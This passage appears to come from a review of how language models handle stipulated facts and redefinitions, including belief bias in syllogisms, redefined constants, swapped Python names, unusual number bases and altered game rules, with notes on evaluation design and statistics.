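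The memorization ratio, an older measure used by Longpre and colleagues (2021) in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, leaves out the other errors. It is the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substituted answers. For Model A this is 27 ÷ 97, or 28%, but a model that gave one correct answer, three fallback answers and 96 irrelevant ones would have a ratio of 75%. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio is also hard to interpret when the model may never have known the original answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) avoids this by using only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

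### Other explanations and how to control for them

**Unfamiliar wording.** A problem full of invented words is harder to follow, for people as well as models. Using bare letters helps measure this effect, as does giving the same items to people, but making two versions exactly equal is difficult. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) asked models for notes from well-known tunes in unusual keys. A model might recall the tune in its normal key and then shift it, which adds a step. Unfamiliarity is also not always the main problem. When Wu and Xiao withheld the definitions of terms, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.2% of questions about redefined common words wrong, against 25.3% for invented words.

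A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Piano" may be one token while "dorvel" is two or three, and *Say Anything but This* (2026) argues that this splitting is a hidden cause of reasoning failures. But more tokens don't always make a task harder. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model counted lists of random strings more accurately than the comparison lists, although each string took about four times as many tokens. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests tasks such as counting characters, random strings were clearly easier than English in 23 of 197 comparisons and clearly harder in two. Neither test involved stipulated properties, so extra tokens could make items about dorvels either harder or easier. The evaluator can control for this by comparing only items with similar token counts, such as those using an invented word and those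 using a longer familiar name like "chest of drawers".

**Ambiguous stipulations.** *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that defines a NAND gate, a standard part of digital circuits, as giving 1 only when both inputs are 1. A real NAND gate gives 0 in that case and 1 in all others. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro accepted the prompt's definition, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected it and used the standard one. Thota and colleagues note that Claude's answer is wrong only if the scoring requires a model to follow the prompt. Starting the definition with "Suppose that" would have removed most of the doubt about which definition to use. Thota and colleagues also label each item "Solve" or "Flag", and the correct response to a "Flag" item is to point out what is missing or contradictory. An evaluator who wants only "Solve" items can have a few people answer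 the items first and discard any they disagree on.

A model that guesses among three colours will be right a third of the time. A model that always gives the fallback answer gets half marks on the two piano versions without using either stipulation. One remedy is to give credit only when a model answers all four versions correctly, which a guesser would manage once in 81 attempts. This can change the results a great deal. *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough* (2026) scored decisions about stored memories in families of four variants, and a Llama model usually got two of the four right but never all four.

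A model can also find the right answer through a word cue. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2022) gives the example "If cats were vegetarians, cats would love carrots", where a model could link "carrots" to "vegetarians" without reasoning about cats. To prevent this in the depot problem, the evaluator can add a second object, so that every version mentions both 2 and 200 kilograms and the model has to match each weight to its object. It is also best to avoid yes-or-no questions, which Alzahrani and colleagues excluded because models that read images tend to answer "yes".

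Thota and colleagues used 30 items, which is too few. They report that a third of each model's errors came from ignoring a redefinition, but two of their three models got only three items wrong, so for each of those two a third is one answer.

Even a model with no content effect will rarely score exactly the same on two groups of questions. The organisers of the SemEval-2026 contest on syllogisms marked systems down for a content effect, and one entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), includes a formula for the difference to expect by chance. Ignoring its direction, the average difference in percentage points is about

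200 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ (πN)),

where a is the model's accuracy as a fraction and N is the number of questions in each group. At 90% accuracy this comes to 6.8 points with 25 questions in each group, 3.4 with 100 and 1.1 with 1,000. For Model B, at about 71% accuracy and 100 questions, it is 5.1 points, so its measured content effect of 2 points is no evidence of a real one. Model A's 26 points are far too many to explain in this way.

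The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and a hundred rewordings of the piano question would not be. Lampinen and colleagues used statistical models that account for some items being harder than others. Repeating the same question doesn't solve the problem. Wu and Xiao took 229 questions that DeepSeek V4 Flash had answered wrongly and asked each ten more times. On 93 of them, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

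### Asking the model to restate the stipulation

A wrong sticker may mean that the model never took in the stipulation. The evaluator can check by asking how much a piano weighs in this problem. Wu and colleagues call this a counterfactual comprehension check. It must be much simpler than the main task, and its answer must differ from the ordinary one. Before interpreting a model's sums in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, so that 10 follows 8, they checked whether the model knew which number follows another. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, usually passed such checks but still did worse under the altered conditions.

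If the model replies that the piano weighs 200 kilograms, its choice of the wrong sticker is little evidence about its ability to reason from a stipulation. If it replies "2 kilograms", the stipulated weight, the evaluator can rule out that the prompt was unreadable or that the model overlooked the sentence. But the model can produce that reply by copying two words from the prompt, so it may not have used the weight when it chose the sticker.

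Models can often state something correctly without applying it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts, such as types of rhyme, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models were asked for examples of concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time. Those models are old now, but Sadhu and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model. When a new fact weakened a conclusion the model had accepted, it said so 95.4% of the time but gave the correct revised answer only 20.3% of the time.

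A restatement may also come from memory instead of the prompt. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models whether definitions were correct after essential parts had been removed. In one case, a version of GPT-5.2 put the missing part back when it paraphrased the definition, then accepted the incomplete text. Similarly, a model that says a piano weighs about 200 kilograms in the usual version may not have read the stipulation. The check is informative only when the stipulated property contradicts the real one.

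The position of the check can also affect the results. Sadhu and colleagues normally asked for the conclusion first and the effect of the new fact second. When they reversed the order, Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning identified weakening facts correctly in 41.4% of cases, down from 80.3%. Its conclusions also got worse, as the gap in accuracy between facts that supported its earlier answer and facts that undermined it grew from 67.0 to 81.6 points. An evaluator should therefore ask for the piano's weight in a separate conversation, where the question cannot affect the model's choice of sticker.

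## Syllogisms with believable, unbelievable and nonsense content

Logic problems avoid most of the trouble with anvils and cactuses, because nobody needs facts about the objects to solve them. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and that depends only on the argument's form. Compare these two syllogisms:

- All birds have backbones. All penguins have backbones. Therefore all penguins are birds.
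- All birds have backbones. All crocodiles have backbones. Therefore all crocodiles are birds.

The penguin argument is invalid, even though its premises and conclusion are all true. The crocodile argument has the same form and true premises but a false conclusion, so this form can't guarantee a true conclusion. Most people notice the mistake in the crocodile argument at once but can easily miss it in the penguin one.

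Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its conclusion, and it can lead people to reject a valid argument. For example, the argument "All birds can fly, and all penguins are birds, so all penguins can fly" is valid, although its first premise and its conclusion are false. In a test of belief bias, the premises are the stipulations, and the fallback answer is "valid" when the conclusion is believable and "invalid" when it is unbelievable.

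The psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard measured belief bias in people in 1983. According to Lampinen and colleagues, participants accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker. Perhaps people check an argument less carefully when they already agree with its conclusion.

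### People and models on the same problems

Lampinen and colleagues compared five language models with 985 people, recruited online in the UK, on three tasks. Much of the later work on belief bias in language models builds on this comparison.

The easiest problems compared sizes. An unbelievable one might begin "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" and offer two endings, that seas are smaller than puddles or that seas are bigger. The first follows from the premise, and the second is true of real seas. Believable premises gave the sizes correctly, and nonsense premises compared things like "kleegs" and "feps".

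The second task was to judge whether syllogisms were valid, again with believable, unbelievable and nonsense content.

The third was the Wason selection task, a puzzle from the 1960s about checking a rule. Suppose four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you must turn over D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break it. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". The researchers compared realistic rules, such as one about passengers and passports, with arbitrary ones, such as one linking plural words to positive emotions. An arbitrary rule doesn't contradict anything people believe, so this task tests whether familiar content helps reasoning more than it tests whether content that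 contradicts beliefs harms it.

The table shows where content made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, meaning one that chance would rarely produce.

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing sizes | No | None of the five |
| Judging syllogisms | Yes | All five |
| Selecting cards | Yes | Chinchilla, PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5, but not PaLM 2-M or Flan-PaLM 2 |

People and models were nearly always right about sizes, so content could have little effect on their accuracy. The models' probabilities still showed lower confidence when the correct ending contradicted ordinary beliefs.

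On syllogisms, people and most of the models tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. This was the main error, and Evans and his colleagues had found it earlier. Even among problems of the same type, models tended to get the same ones wrong as people did.

The card task was so hard that people did no better than chance overall. After the first 625 participants did badly, the researchers recruited another 360 and offered them a bonus for a correct answer, but the bonus made no significant difference. Only the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, and they did so only with realistic rules.

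People and models were both slightly biased towards calling nonsense syllogisms valid, and GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla were strongly biased this way, whatever the form of the argument. Those two models would have scored highly on a test containing only valid nonsense syllogisms because of this bias, so a nonsense version of a test needs as many invalid arguments as valid ones.

All five models date from 2022 or 2023, and none is a reasoning model. The researchers also didn't let the models write out any steps. Instead, they compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers, which is rather like asking a person for a snap judgement.

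### More forms of argument and newer models

In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) tested arguments other than syllogisms. Their test, CounterLogic, has 1,800 problems in nine logical forms. They started from triples of nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, and made statements that kept the nesting ("all cats are felines") or inverted it ("all felines are cats"). They combined these statements into arguments, balancing valid against invalid ones and conclusions that matched real-world knowledge against conclusions that contradicted it. Some arguments needed extra steps.

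The researchers tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 on CounterLogic and five older datasets. The models included GPT-4o and two reasoning models, o3-mini and a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Average accuracy was 72% when the conclusion matched real-world knowledge and 58% when it conflicted, a drop of 14 points. The drop was largest on syllogisms, at 27 points. *If Pigs Could Fly… Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals?* (Balappanawar, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gave 27 points as the average drop across all the tasks.

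These comparisons cover only valid arguments, so they show how often models reject a valid argument because of its conclusion, but not how often they accept an invalid one, which was the bigger problem for people.

The gap depended much more on the form of the argument than on its length. Longer arguments did not widen it, so models weren't simply losing track of the steps. The gap was minimal for arguments like "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", but passed 30 points for two forms that involve negation. One of these rules out an alternative, as in this valid argument with an absurd conclusion: "Either all cats are Siamese or all felines are cats; some felines are not cats; therefore all cats are Siamese."

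The models were told to reason only from the premises, so they probably didn't lose all of that accuracy by failing to realise that the premises were stipulations. Joishy and colleagues suspected that the models could apply the rules of logic but couldn't set aside what they had learned. They tried a remedy called Flag & Reason, in which the model first judges whether the conclusion is true in the real world and then whether it follows from the premises. This halved the gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4. The arguments had not changed, so at least part of the original drop can't have come from an inability to follow them.

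Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 and made three further versions of each: one with nonsense words, one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. Twelve models did better when logic and belief agreed. The average advantage was 10.8 points, but it was under 2 points for the best models and as high as 46.9 for the weakest.

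The high figures may have little to do with belief, because the researchers counted nonsense conclusions as not believable. This put valid nonsense syllogisms in the group where logic and belief conflict, and invalid ones in the group where they agree. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 "agreeing" items were invalid, against only 20 of the 78 "conflicting" ones. A model that always answered "invalid" would get 78% of the agreeing items right and 26% of the conflicting ones, a gap of 52 points, which is larger than any the researchers found. The low figures for the best models are easier to trust, since those models can't have strongly favoured either answer.

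### The SemEval-2026 contest

One of the 2026 tasks in SemEval, a yearly series of contests in language processing, was about belief bias. Teams had to build systems that judge whether a syllogism is valid, whatever its content. In one training example, the conclusion that every canine is a mammal is true but doesn't follow from the premises, which are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. Further subtasks added irrelevant premises, which the system had to pick out, and extended the problems to 12 languages.

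Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, count 960 syllogisms in the English training data, divided almost evenly among the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. The organisers ranked systems by a combined score:

combined score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and accuracy and content effect are both in percentage points. A system with 98% accuracy scores 98 if its content effect is zero, 58 if it is one point and 41 if it is three.

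At least two teams scored 100 on the basic English task, and both used an ordinary program instead of the language model to make the final decision. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller and faster models, replace the nouns with letters and simplify the wording. The penguin argument would become "All A are B. All C are B. All C are A." The program then looked up the form in a table. Syllogisms have 256 possible forms, of which 24 are valid. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used the same approach. Belief can't influence the lookup, because it uses only the argument's form.

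When Gemini 3 Flash judged the same syllogisms by itself, it was right 98.43% of the time but scored only 45.74. Muhamad and colleagues report that the model sometimes accepted plausible conclusions that didn't follow, and sometimes made mistakes with phrases such as "a number of". The second kind of error is unrelated to belief.

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* argues that the score is far too sensitive to a few errors like these. The test had only 191 syllogisms, or about 48 of each kind. By chance alone, a system that is 98% accurate on every kind should show a content effect of about 2.3 points, enough to cut its score by more than half. Even in a test of 1,000 syllogisms, a single wrong answer could lower an otherwise perfect system's score by more than 15 points. Only four of the real entries had a larger content effect than chance would explain, based on the paper's simulations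 of systems with no bias.

Another weakness of the contest's measure of content effect is that only half of it concerns belief. It averages the accuracy gap between believable and unbelievable syllogisms with the gap between valid and invalid ones. In one of Akinfaderin and Diallo's experiments, a language model extracted the form of each syllogism and the logic program Z3 judged its validity. Accuracy was about 98% on invalid syllogisms and 52% on valid ones, because a mistake in extracting a valid form nearly always turns it into an invalid one. Believability changed accuracy by less than four points, yet the measured content effect was 26.28.

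Some of the training data was also mislabelled. In one example, the premises are that all animals are flightless and that all birds are animals, and the conclusion is that no bird can fly. The conclusion follows, but the example was labelled "invalid", the answer belief bias would produce. The organisers seem to have corrected such mistakes in the test data.

### Writing out the steps

Gemini 3 Flash made too few errors to show much of a content effect. Smaller models make enough errors to study, and their results show how much difference intermediate steps can make. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built a set of 1,280 syllogisms and compared immediate answers with step-by-step ones on the 30% set aside for testing. The table gives the percentage correct for two of the models they tested, the reasoning model Qwen3-14B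 and the non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-32B.

| Syllogism | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, with steps | Qwen3-14B, immediate | Qwen3-14B, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

The content effect fell from about 35 points to under 10 for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 21 to under 2 for Qwen3-14B. People mostly err by accepting invalid arguments for believable conclusions, whereas Qwen3-14B's immediate answers mostly erred by rejecting valid arguments for unbelievable ones.

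Reasoning step by step doesn't always reduce belief bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that step-by-step answers often had the same bias as immediate ones. A model would write what looked like a logical analysis but base its verdict on a fact, such as that birds aren't cows, despite instructions to ignore whether the statements were realistic. In Akinfaderin and Diallo's tests, adding worked reasoning to the examples in the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's content effect from 3.8 to 10.1 points on the contest's measure.

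The length and quality of the reasoning may be part of the explanation. The step-by-step answers in *Abstract Activation Spaces* were limited to 512 tokens, and a reasoning model often writes many times that. Sadhu and colleagues found that long reasoning also helped with a related bias, towards conclusions the model has already accepted. On rules with exceptions, the gap between facts that supported the earlier conclusion and facts that undermined it was less than one point for Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning but more than 90 points for GPT-5.1, so a newer and more capable model isn't necessarily less biased.

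### Validity and plausibility inside a model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of belief bias inside the models. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for syllogisms that a model judged valid, then subtracted the average for those it judged invalid. The difference is a direction, a set of changes to the numbers that leads from "invalid" to "valid". They used the same method on statements that the model judged true or false to find a second direction, which represents plausibility.

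If a model treated the two questions separately, their directions should have little in common. The researchers compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 for the two models in the table. Two control directions, one for whether a request is harmful and one for whether one category contains another, had similarities of between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction. So the overlap wasn't just a result of both questions having two possible answers.

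The overlap also affects the models' answers. Adding the plausibility direction to the activations in certain late layers often changed a model's answer from "invalid" to "valid". Adding the validity direction could likewise change a model's answer about whether a statement was true. Models in which the two directions were more similar tended to have larger content effects.

To separate the two, the researchers subtracted a model's average activations when it was judging truth from its average activations when it was judging validity. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at one layer while the model judged syllogisms. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the content effect from 35 points to 7 and slightly improved accuracy, without further training. In Qwen3-14B, the effect fell from 21 points to 4.

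However, the two directions were about as similar when the models wrote out their reasoning, even though the content effect was then much smaller. So the overlap alone can't determine how biased the answers are. The researchers examined the activations only at the last moment before the answer. By then, a model that has reasoned in writing may have such clear evidence about validity that plausibility makes little difference, though the experiments don't test this.

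They also do not show why the overlap exists. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that it comes from the training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises. Valid arguments for false conclusions, such as that penguins can fly, are rare. A model that learned to treat "valid" and "true" as nearly the same would therefore seldom go wrong in predicting text. Lampinen and colleagues had raised a similar possibility, as well as a simpler one, that models learn to copy these errors from people's writing.

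### A failure of abstraction, or an ordinary way of reasoning

Critics of language models often take content effects as evidence that the models match patterns rather than reason. The argument has some force, because someone who understands that a form is valid should be able to apply it to penguins, crocodiles or brolps. A content effect means that something other than the form is affecting the answer.

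But by the same argument, people wouldn't really reason either. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which even academic mathematicians got fewer than half of the Wason problems right when the rule was arbitrary. They suggest that abstract reasoning is a matter of degree in both people and models, and that it depends partly on content.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested whether people and models resemble each other in more than their scores. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. In one, Ali is south of Chicago and turns around, and the choice is whether Chicago is now north or south of him. It is still north. People averaged 71%, and their accuracy depended on details that should not matter. For example, they did better with Chicago than with a painting in the same position. A second group of 70 people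 tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same problem again, so the errors weren't just lapses of attention.

Many of the scenarios that were hard for people were also hard for the models. Across problem categories, the results of one small model, Gemma 4 12B, correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy. The researchers also tested this model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words. They replaced each head's output with its output for a slightly different scenario and measured the effect on the answer. Some heads responded mostly to changes that alter the correct answer, such as "north" to "south", and others mostly to changes that don't, such as "painting" to "mountain".

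Switching off the heads that responded to irrelevant content made the model's answers much less like people's. Although the model also represented the abstract relation, switching off the heads that responded to it had less effect than switching off heads at random. Switching off the content heads also reduced accuracy more than switching off the relation heads, so the content heads weren't only a source of errors.

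Everyday scenarios, however, are a weaker test of abstraction than syllogisms, because readers are supposed to use background knowledge. In one pair, coffee or stew is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The answer key says that both get colder. 79% of people agreed about the coffee, but fewer than 1% agreed about the stew. They may have assumed that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew. That is a sensible way to fill in the story, so the shared "errors" look less like failures of reasoning.

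The human comparison is a good reason not to treat a content effect as proof that a model can't reason. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model will keep to a stipulation should still count the wrong answers as errors. The comparison also fits the strongest models less well. In Studdiford and Lupyan's test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above people, and their answers resembled people's less closely because they avoided many of the common mistakes. The researchers could not examine the internal workings of these two models, but they suspect that further training taught them to form abstractions suited to the task without making them any worse at matching patterns.

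## Familiar words, numbers and rules given new meanings

A redefinition gives a familiar word, symbol or quantity a new meaning or value for the length of a problem. If a problem sets π to 462, the model has to use 462 wherever it would normally use 3.14159. A model can judge a syllogism about penguins correctly while ignoring everything it knows about penguins, but it has to use a redefinition to solve the problem. Researchers have redefined symbols, programming languages, physical constants and the rules of games, and for a while the results suggested that larger models handled redefinitions worse.

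### Pi as 462

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. The contest received 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes. One winning task, Xudong Shen's Redefine, has 1,244 short items. In a typical item, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The model chooses between "4", which follows from the redefinition, and "3", which follows from π's usual value. People who checked a sample of the items agreed with the answer key every time.

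In every model family, the largest model scored lower than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but in more than half of the families the largest did no better than guessing. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the ordinary meanings more firmly, which makes those meanings harder to override. They worried that such models might also ignore up-to-date search results that contradict their training.

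But the small models may not have understood the redefinitions any better. The correct answer about π is the first digit of a number in the prompt, so a model could get it by copying. Another Redefine problem requires treating numbers as text and giving the first digit of 998+109. The correct answer is 9, and the fallback answer is 1, the first digit of the ordinary sum, 1,107. A model too weak to add is not especially likely to choose 1. Part of the decline may therefore come from abilities that the small models lacked.

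Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, proposed a similar explanation for the contest's results as a whole. They suggested that a small model can do neither the real task nor an easier, misleading one that resembles it. A medium-sized model does the misleading task instead of the real one, while a large enough model can ignore the misleading task and do the real one. They tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the original contest. As the models grew, accuracy fell and then rose again on six of the 11 tasks, and rose throughout on a seventh.

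Redefine was one of the four tasks on which PaLM kept getting worse as model size increased. With one solved example in the prompt, PaLM's results were roughly flat across sizes, and adding written reasoning to the example raised the largest model's score by only about six percentage points. So the finding that performance can start improving again at larger sizes, which people often cite against the contest's conclusions, didn't apply to redefinition at the time.

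Wu and Xiao found that two later models, GPT-6-astra and GPT-5.6-terra, nearly always followed the new meaning on the same 1,244 items. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another 2026 model, did so only 63.0% of the time. The problem therefore persists in some recent models, though not in the strongest ones.

### Swapped names in Python

"Redefine π as 462" is an odd request, and a model could be forgiven for not knowing how seriously to take it. Programming languages avoid this difficulty, because they have exact rules for changing what a name means. In Python, `len` gives the length of something and `print` displays it. A programmer can exchange them with one line:

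`len, print = print, len`

Once `len` and `print` are swapped, `len("cat")` displays the word "cat" and `print("cat")` returns 3. The computer carries out the swap whether or not the programmer intended it, so nobody has to guess the intent.

In 2023, Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested GPT-3 and related models on programs with swapped names. According to Wu and colleagues, the models did poorly, which suggests that their understanding of code may have been shallow. A human programmer would find the swap irritating but could follow it, perhaps with a written note, because a Python name is only a label and the rest of the language stays the same.

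A language model is likely to misread the swapped `len` because the name means length in nearly all the code it learned from, and treating that meaning as fixed almost never reduces accuracy in training. The swap shows whether a model follows the rule that a name means whatever the program last assigned to it, or just the habit of reading `len` as length. In ordinary programs, the two always give the same result. Researchers have used the same idea on planning problems by renaming the actions.

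### Adding in base 11 and counting from one

Wu and colleagues ran the broadest study of altered conventions, changing the usual conditions of 11 tasks. They reasoned that a model with a general method for addition should be able to add in any number base, while a model that had mostly learned base-10 sums would do much worse in other bases.

In one prompt, Wu and colleagues ask for 59 + 37 in base 11, where the digits are 0 to 9 and then A, for ten. Nine and seven make sixteen, which is one eleven and five left over, so the last digit is 5 and 1 carries. Five, three and the carried 1 make nine, so the answer is 95. A model that fell back on base 10 would answer 96. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 two-digit sums in each base and left out any whose answer would be the same in base 10.

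Their comprehension check asked what number follows another. Half of the questions required a carry and half didn't, so a model couldn't pass by always carrying. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

| Base | Next number | Sum, immediate answer | Sum, with steps | Sum, with steps and 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
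| 11 | 91.0 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 could nearly always count in base 9, yet it got most of the sums wrong. Its accuracy seems to have depended on how much of each base it had seen. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, and hardly anyone uses 9 or 11, and GPT-4 did far better in base 8 than in base 9. Some bases may be harder than base 10, since base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. But difficulty doesn't explain the gap between bases 8 and 9, because base 8 should be at least as hard.

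With 16 worked examples in the prompt (last column), GPT-4 got 88.4% of the base-9 sums right. The failure therefore looks less deep, since the model could carry out most of the procedure after seeing it demonstrated. It still made errors in base 9 that it almost never made in base 10. Fewer examples didn't always help, and a single one lowered accuracy in base 11 from 56.5% to 25.7%.

Another task used an invented programming language, ThonPy, which is the same as Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1, as some real languages do, instead of from 0. One test program starts at position 1 of a list, takes every second item from there, and adds up the even numbers among them. In the list [4, 88], position 1 holds 88 in Python and 4 in ThonPy, so the correct output is 4 and the fallback answer is 88.

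The comprehension check tested simpler tasks, such as finding the item at position 4 of "qrstu", which is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it passed 90.9% of these checks. On the full programs, its accuracy was 73.5% in Python and 24.8% in ThonPy. GPT-3.5 did worse on the ThonPy programs, at 10.6%, but it also failed about three quarters of the checks. GPT-3.5's errors may only mean that it didn't understand the new convention, but that doesn't explain GPT-4's errors.

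The change in ThonPy also affects several of Python's built-in functions, but not all in the same way. For example, a range with no stated start now begins at 1, but its end point is unchanged. A careful programmer could make mistakes here too. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people could adapt to such conditions if they had enough time.

In their chess task, GPT-4 had to say whether the first four moves of a game were legal. When prompted to reason step by step, it was right 87.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the prompt swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops. GPT-4 named the new starting squares perfectly but apparently did not use them in judging the moves.

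Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 mostly did better than chance under the altered conditions, and that models better at the ordinary version of a task were usually better at the altered one too. They don't conclude that the models were merely reciting, but describe reasoning and memorisation as the ends of a scale, with a model's behaviour on most tasks somewhere in between.

### New values for constants and units

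Physical constants are useful to redefine because models have memorised their real values so well. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) assigned new values to well-known constants and units of measure, then asked questions that depended on them. Larger models did worse, as they had on Redefine, and were more confident in their wrong answers. Prompt style and answer format both affected the results, but neither stopped models from reverting to memorised values.

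Questions about a changed constant can vary greatly in difficulty. If a problem sets the speed of light to 100 metres per second, a model can state the speed by copying it from the prompt. To say how long light takes to travel 500 metres, it has to divide by the new speed and get five seconds, whereas the real figure is under two millionths of a second. A question about a racing car that does 110 metres per second is harder still, because the car would now be faster than light. The evaluator would then be testing an altered law of physics, and would have to decide what that law permits.

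Redefining a unit can create an ambiguity that is harder to notice. Suppose that a minute has 100 seconds, and a problem asks how many seconds there are in half an hour. The answer is 3,000 if an hour still has 60 minutes, but 1,800, the same as the fallback answer, if an hour keeps its real length. The two-gram anvil had the same kind of ambiguity. Asking about three minutes instead avoids it, since the answer is 300 on either reading and the fallback answer is 180.

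*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) found a failure that counting fallback answers would miss. It tested eight models that read both images and text on 159 questions about moving objects, each of which supplied a real-world scale. In an invented example, a car moves twice its own length every second. Its speed is 8 metres per second if the question gives its length as 4 metres, and 80 metres per second if the question gives it as 40 metres.

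The researchers multiplied the stated scale by factors from 0.01 to 100 and measured how the answers changed. If α is the factor, the size of the response is roughly

new answer ÷ original answer = α^*s*,

where *s* is the slope. A model that fully uses the stated scale has a slope of 1, and one that ignores it has a slope of 0. For four of the eight models the median slope was about 0.7, which means that a tenfold increase in the scale raised the answer by a factor of only about five. Those models would typically put the 40-metre car at 40 metres per second. That matches neither the stipulation nor a real car.

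For each model, between a sixth and two fifths of the questions had a slope below 0.5. Every model, including the strongest, was more accurate at the original scale than at larger or smaller ones. The formula also fitted the answers to individual questions well, so a slope of 0.7 apparently reflects a compromise between the number in the prompt and the number the model would have predicted, not just a mix of questions where it followed the scale and questions where it ignored it. If "40 metres" looked like a typing error, that would be a reason to answer 8, but it's hard to think of a good reason to answer 40.

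### Soccer with altered rules

The tasks so far combine a new convention with work that is hard in itself, such as tracing a program. Albright and colleagues made the work as easy as they could. In their soccer shoot-outs, a model only has to count ten shots and compare two totals, and they prompt it to reason before answering.

They tested 14 models under the ordinary rules and six altered versions. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Llama Nemotron Ultra, were right every time under all seven sets of rules. The other 12 averaged 96% correct under the ordinary rules and 89% under the version in which a team scored by missing the net. Gemma 2 27B fell from 81% to 48%, which accounted for about two fifths of the average drop, while Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes under either set of rules.

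Albright and colleagues are cautious about attributing the whole difference to memories of real soccer. In a separate test of six models, the models tended to be less confident in their wrong answers. This fits ordinary miscounting at least as well as it fits a firm belief that hits score points. Counting how often a model named the team with more hits would help distinguish the two explanations.

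When the researchers then added three solved games to each prompt, average accuracy across all the models fell from 90.7% to 77.8% under the missing rule. It fell nearly as much under the ordinary rules, from 96.4% to 84.6%, so the examples didn't specifically make the models return to old habits.

Part of the fall comes from how the researchers chose the games. They took the examples and the new questions from the half of the original games on which the models had done worst, which would lower scores even if the examples had no effect. But this can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored only 88% under the missing rule, because it had made no mistakes on the original games. Albright and colleagues suspect that the prompt format was unfamiliar to the models. Worked examples had greatly helped GPT-4 in base 9, but those examples showed each step of the calculation.

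### A chair called a blomwich

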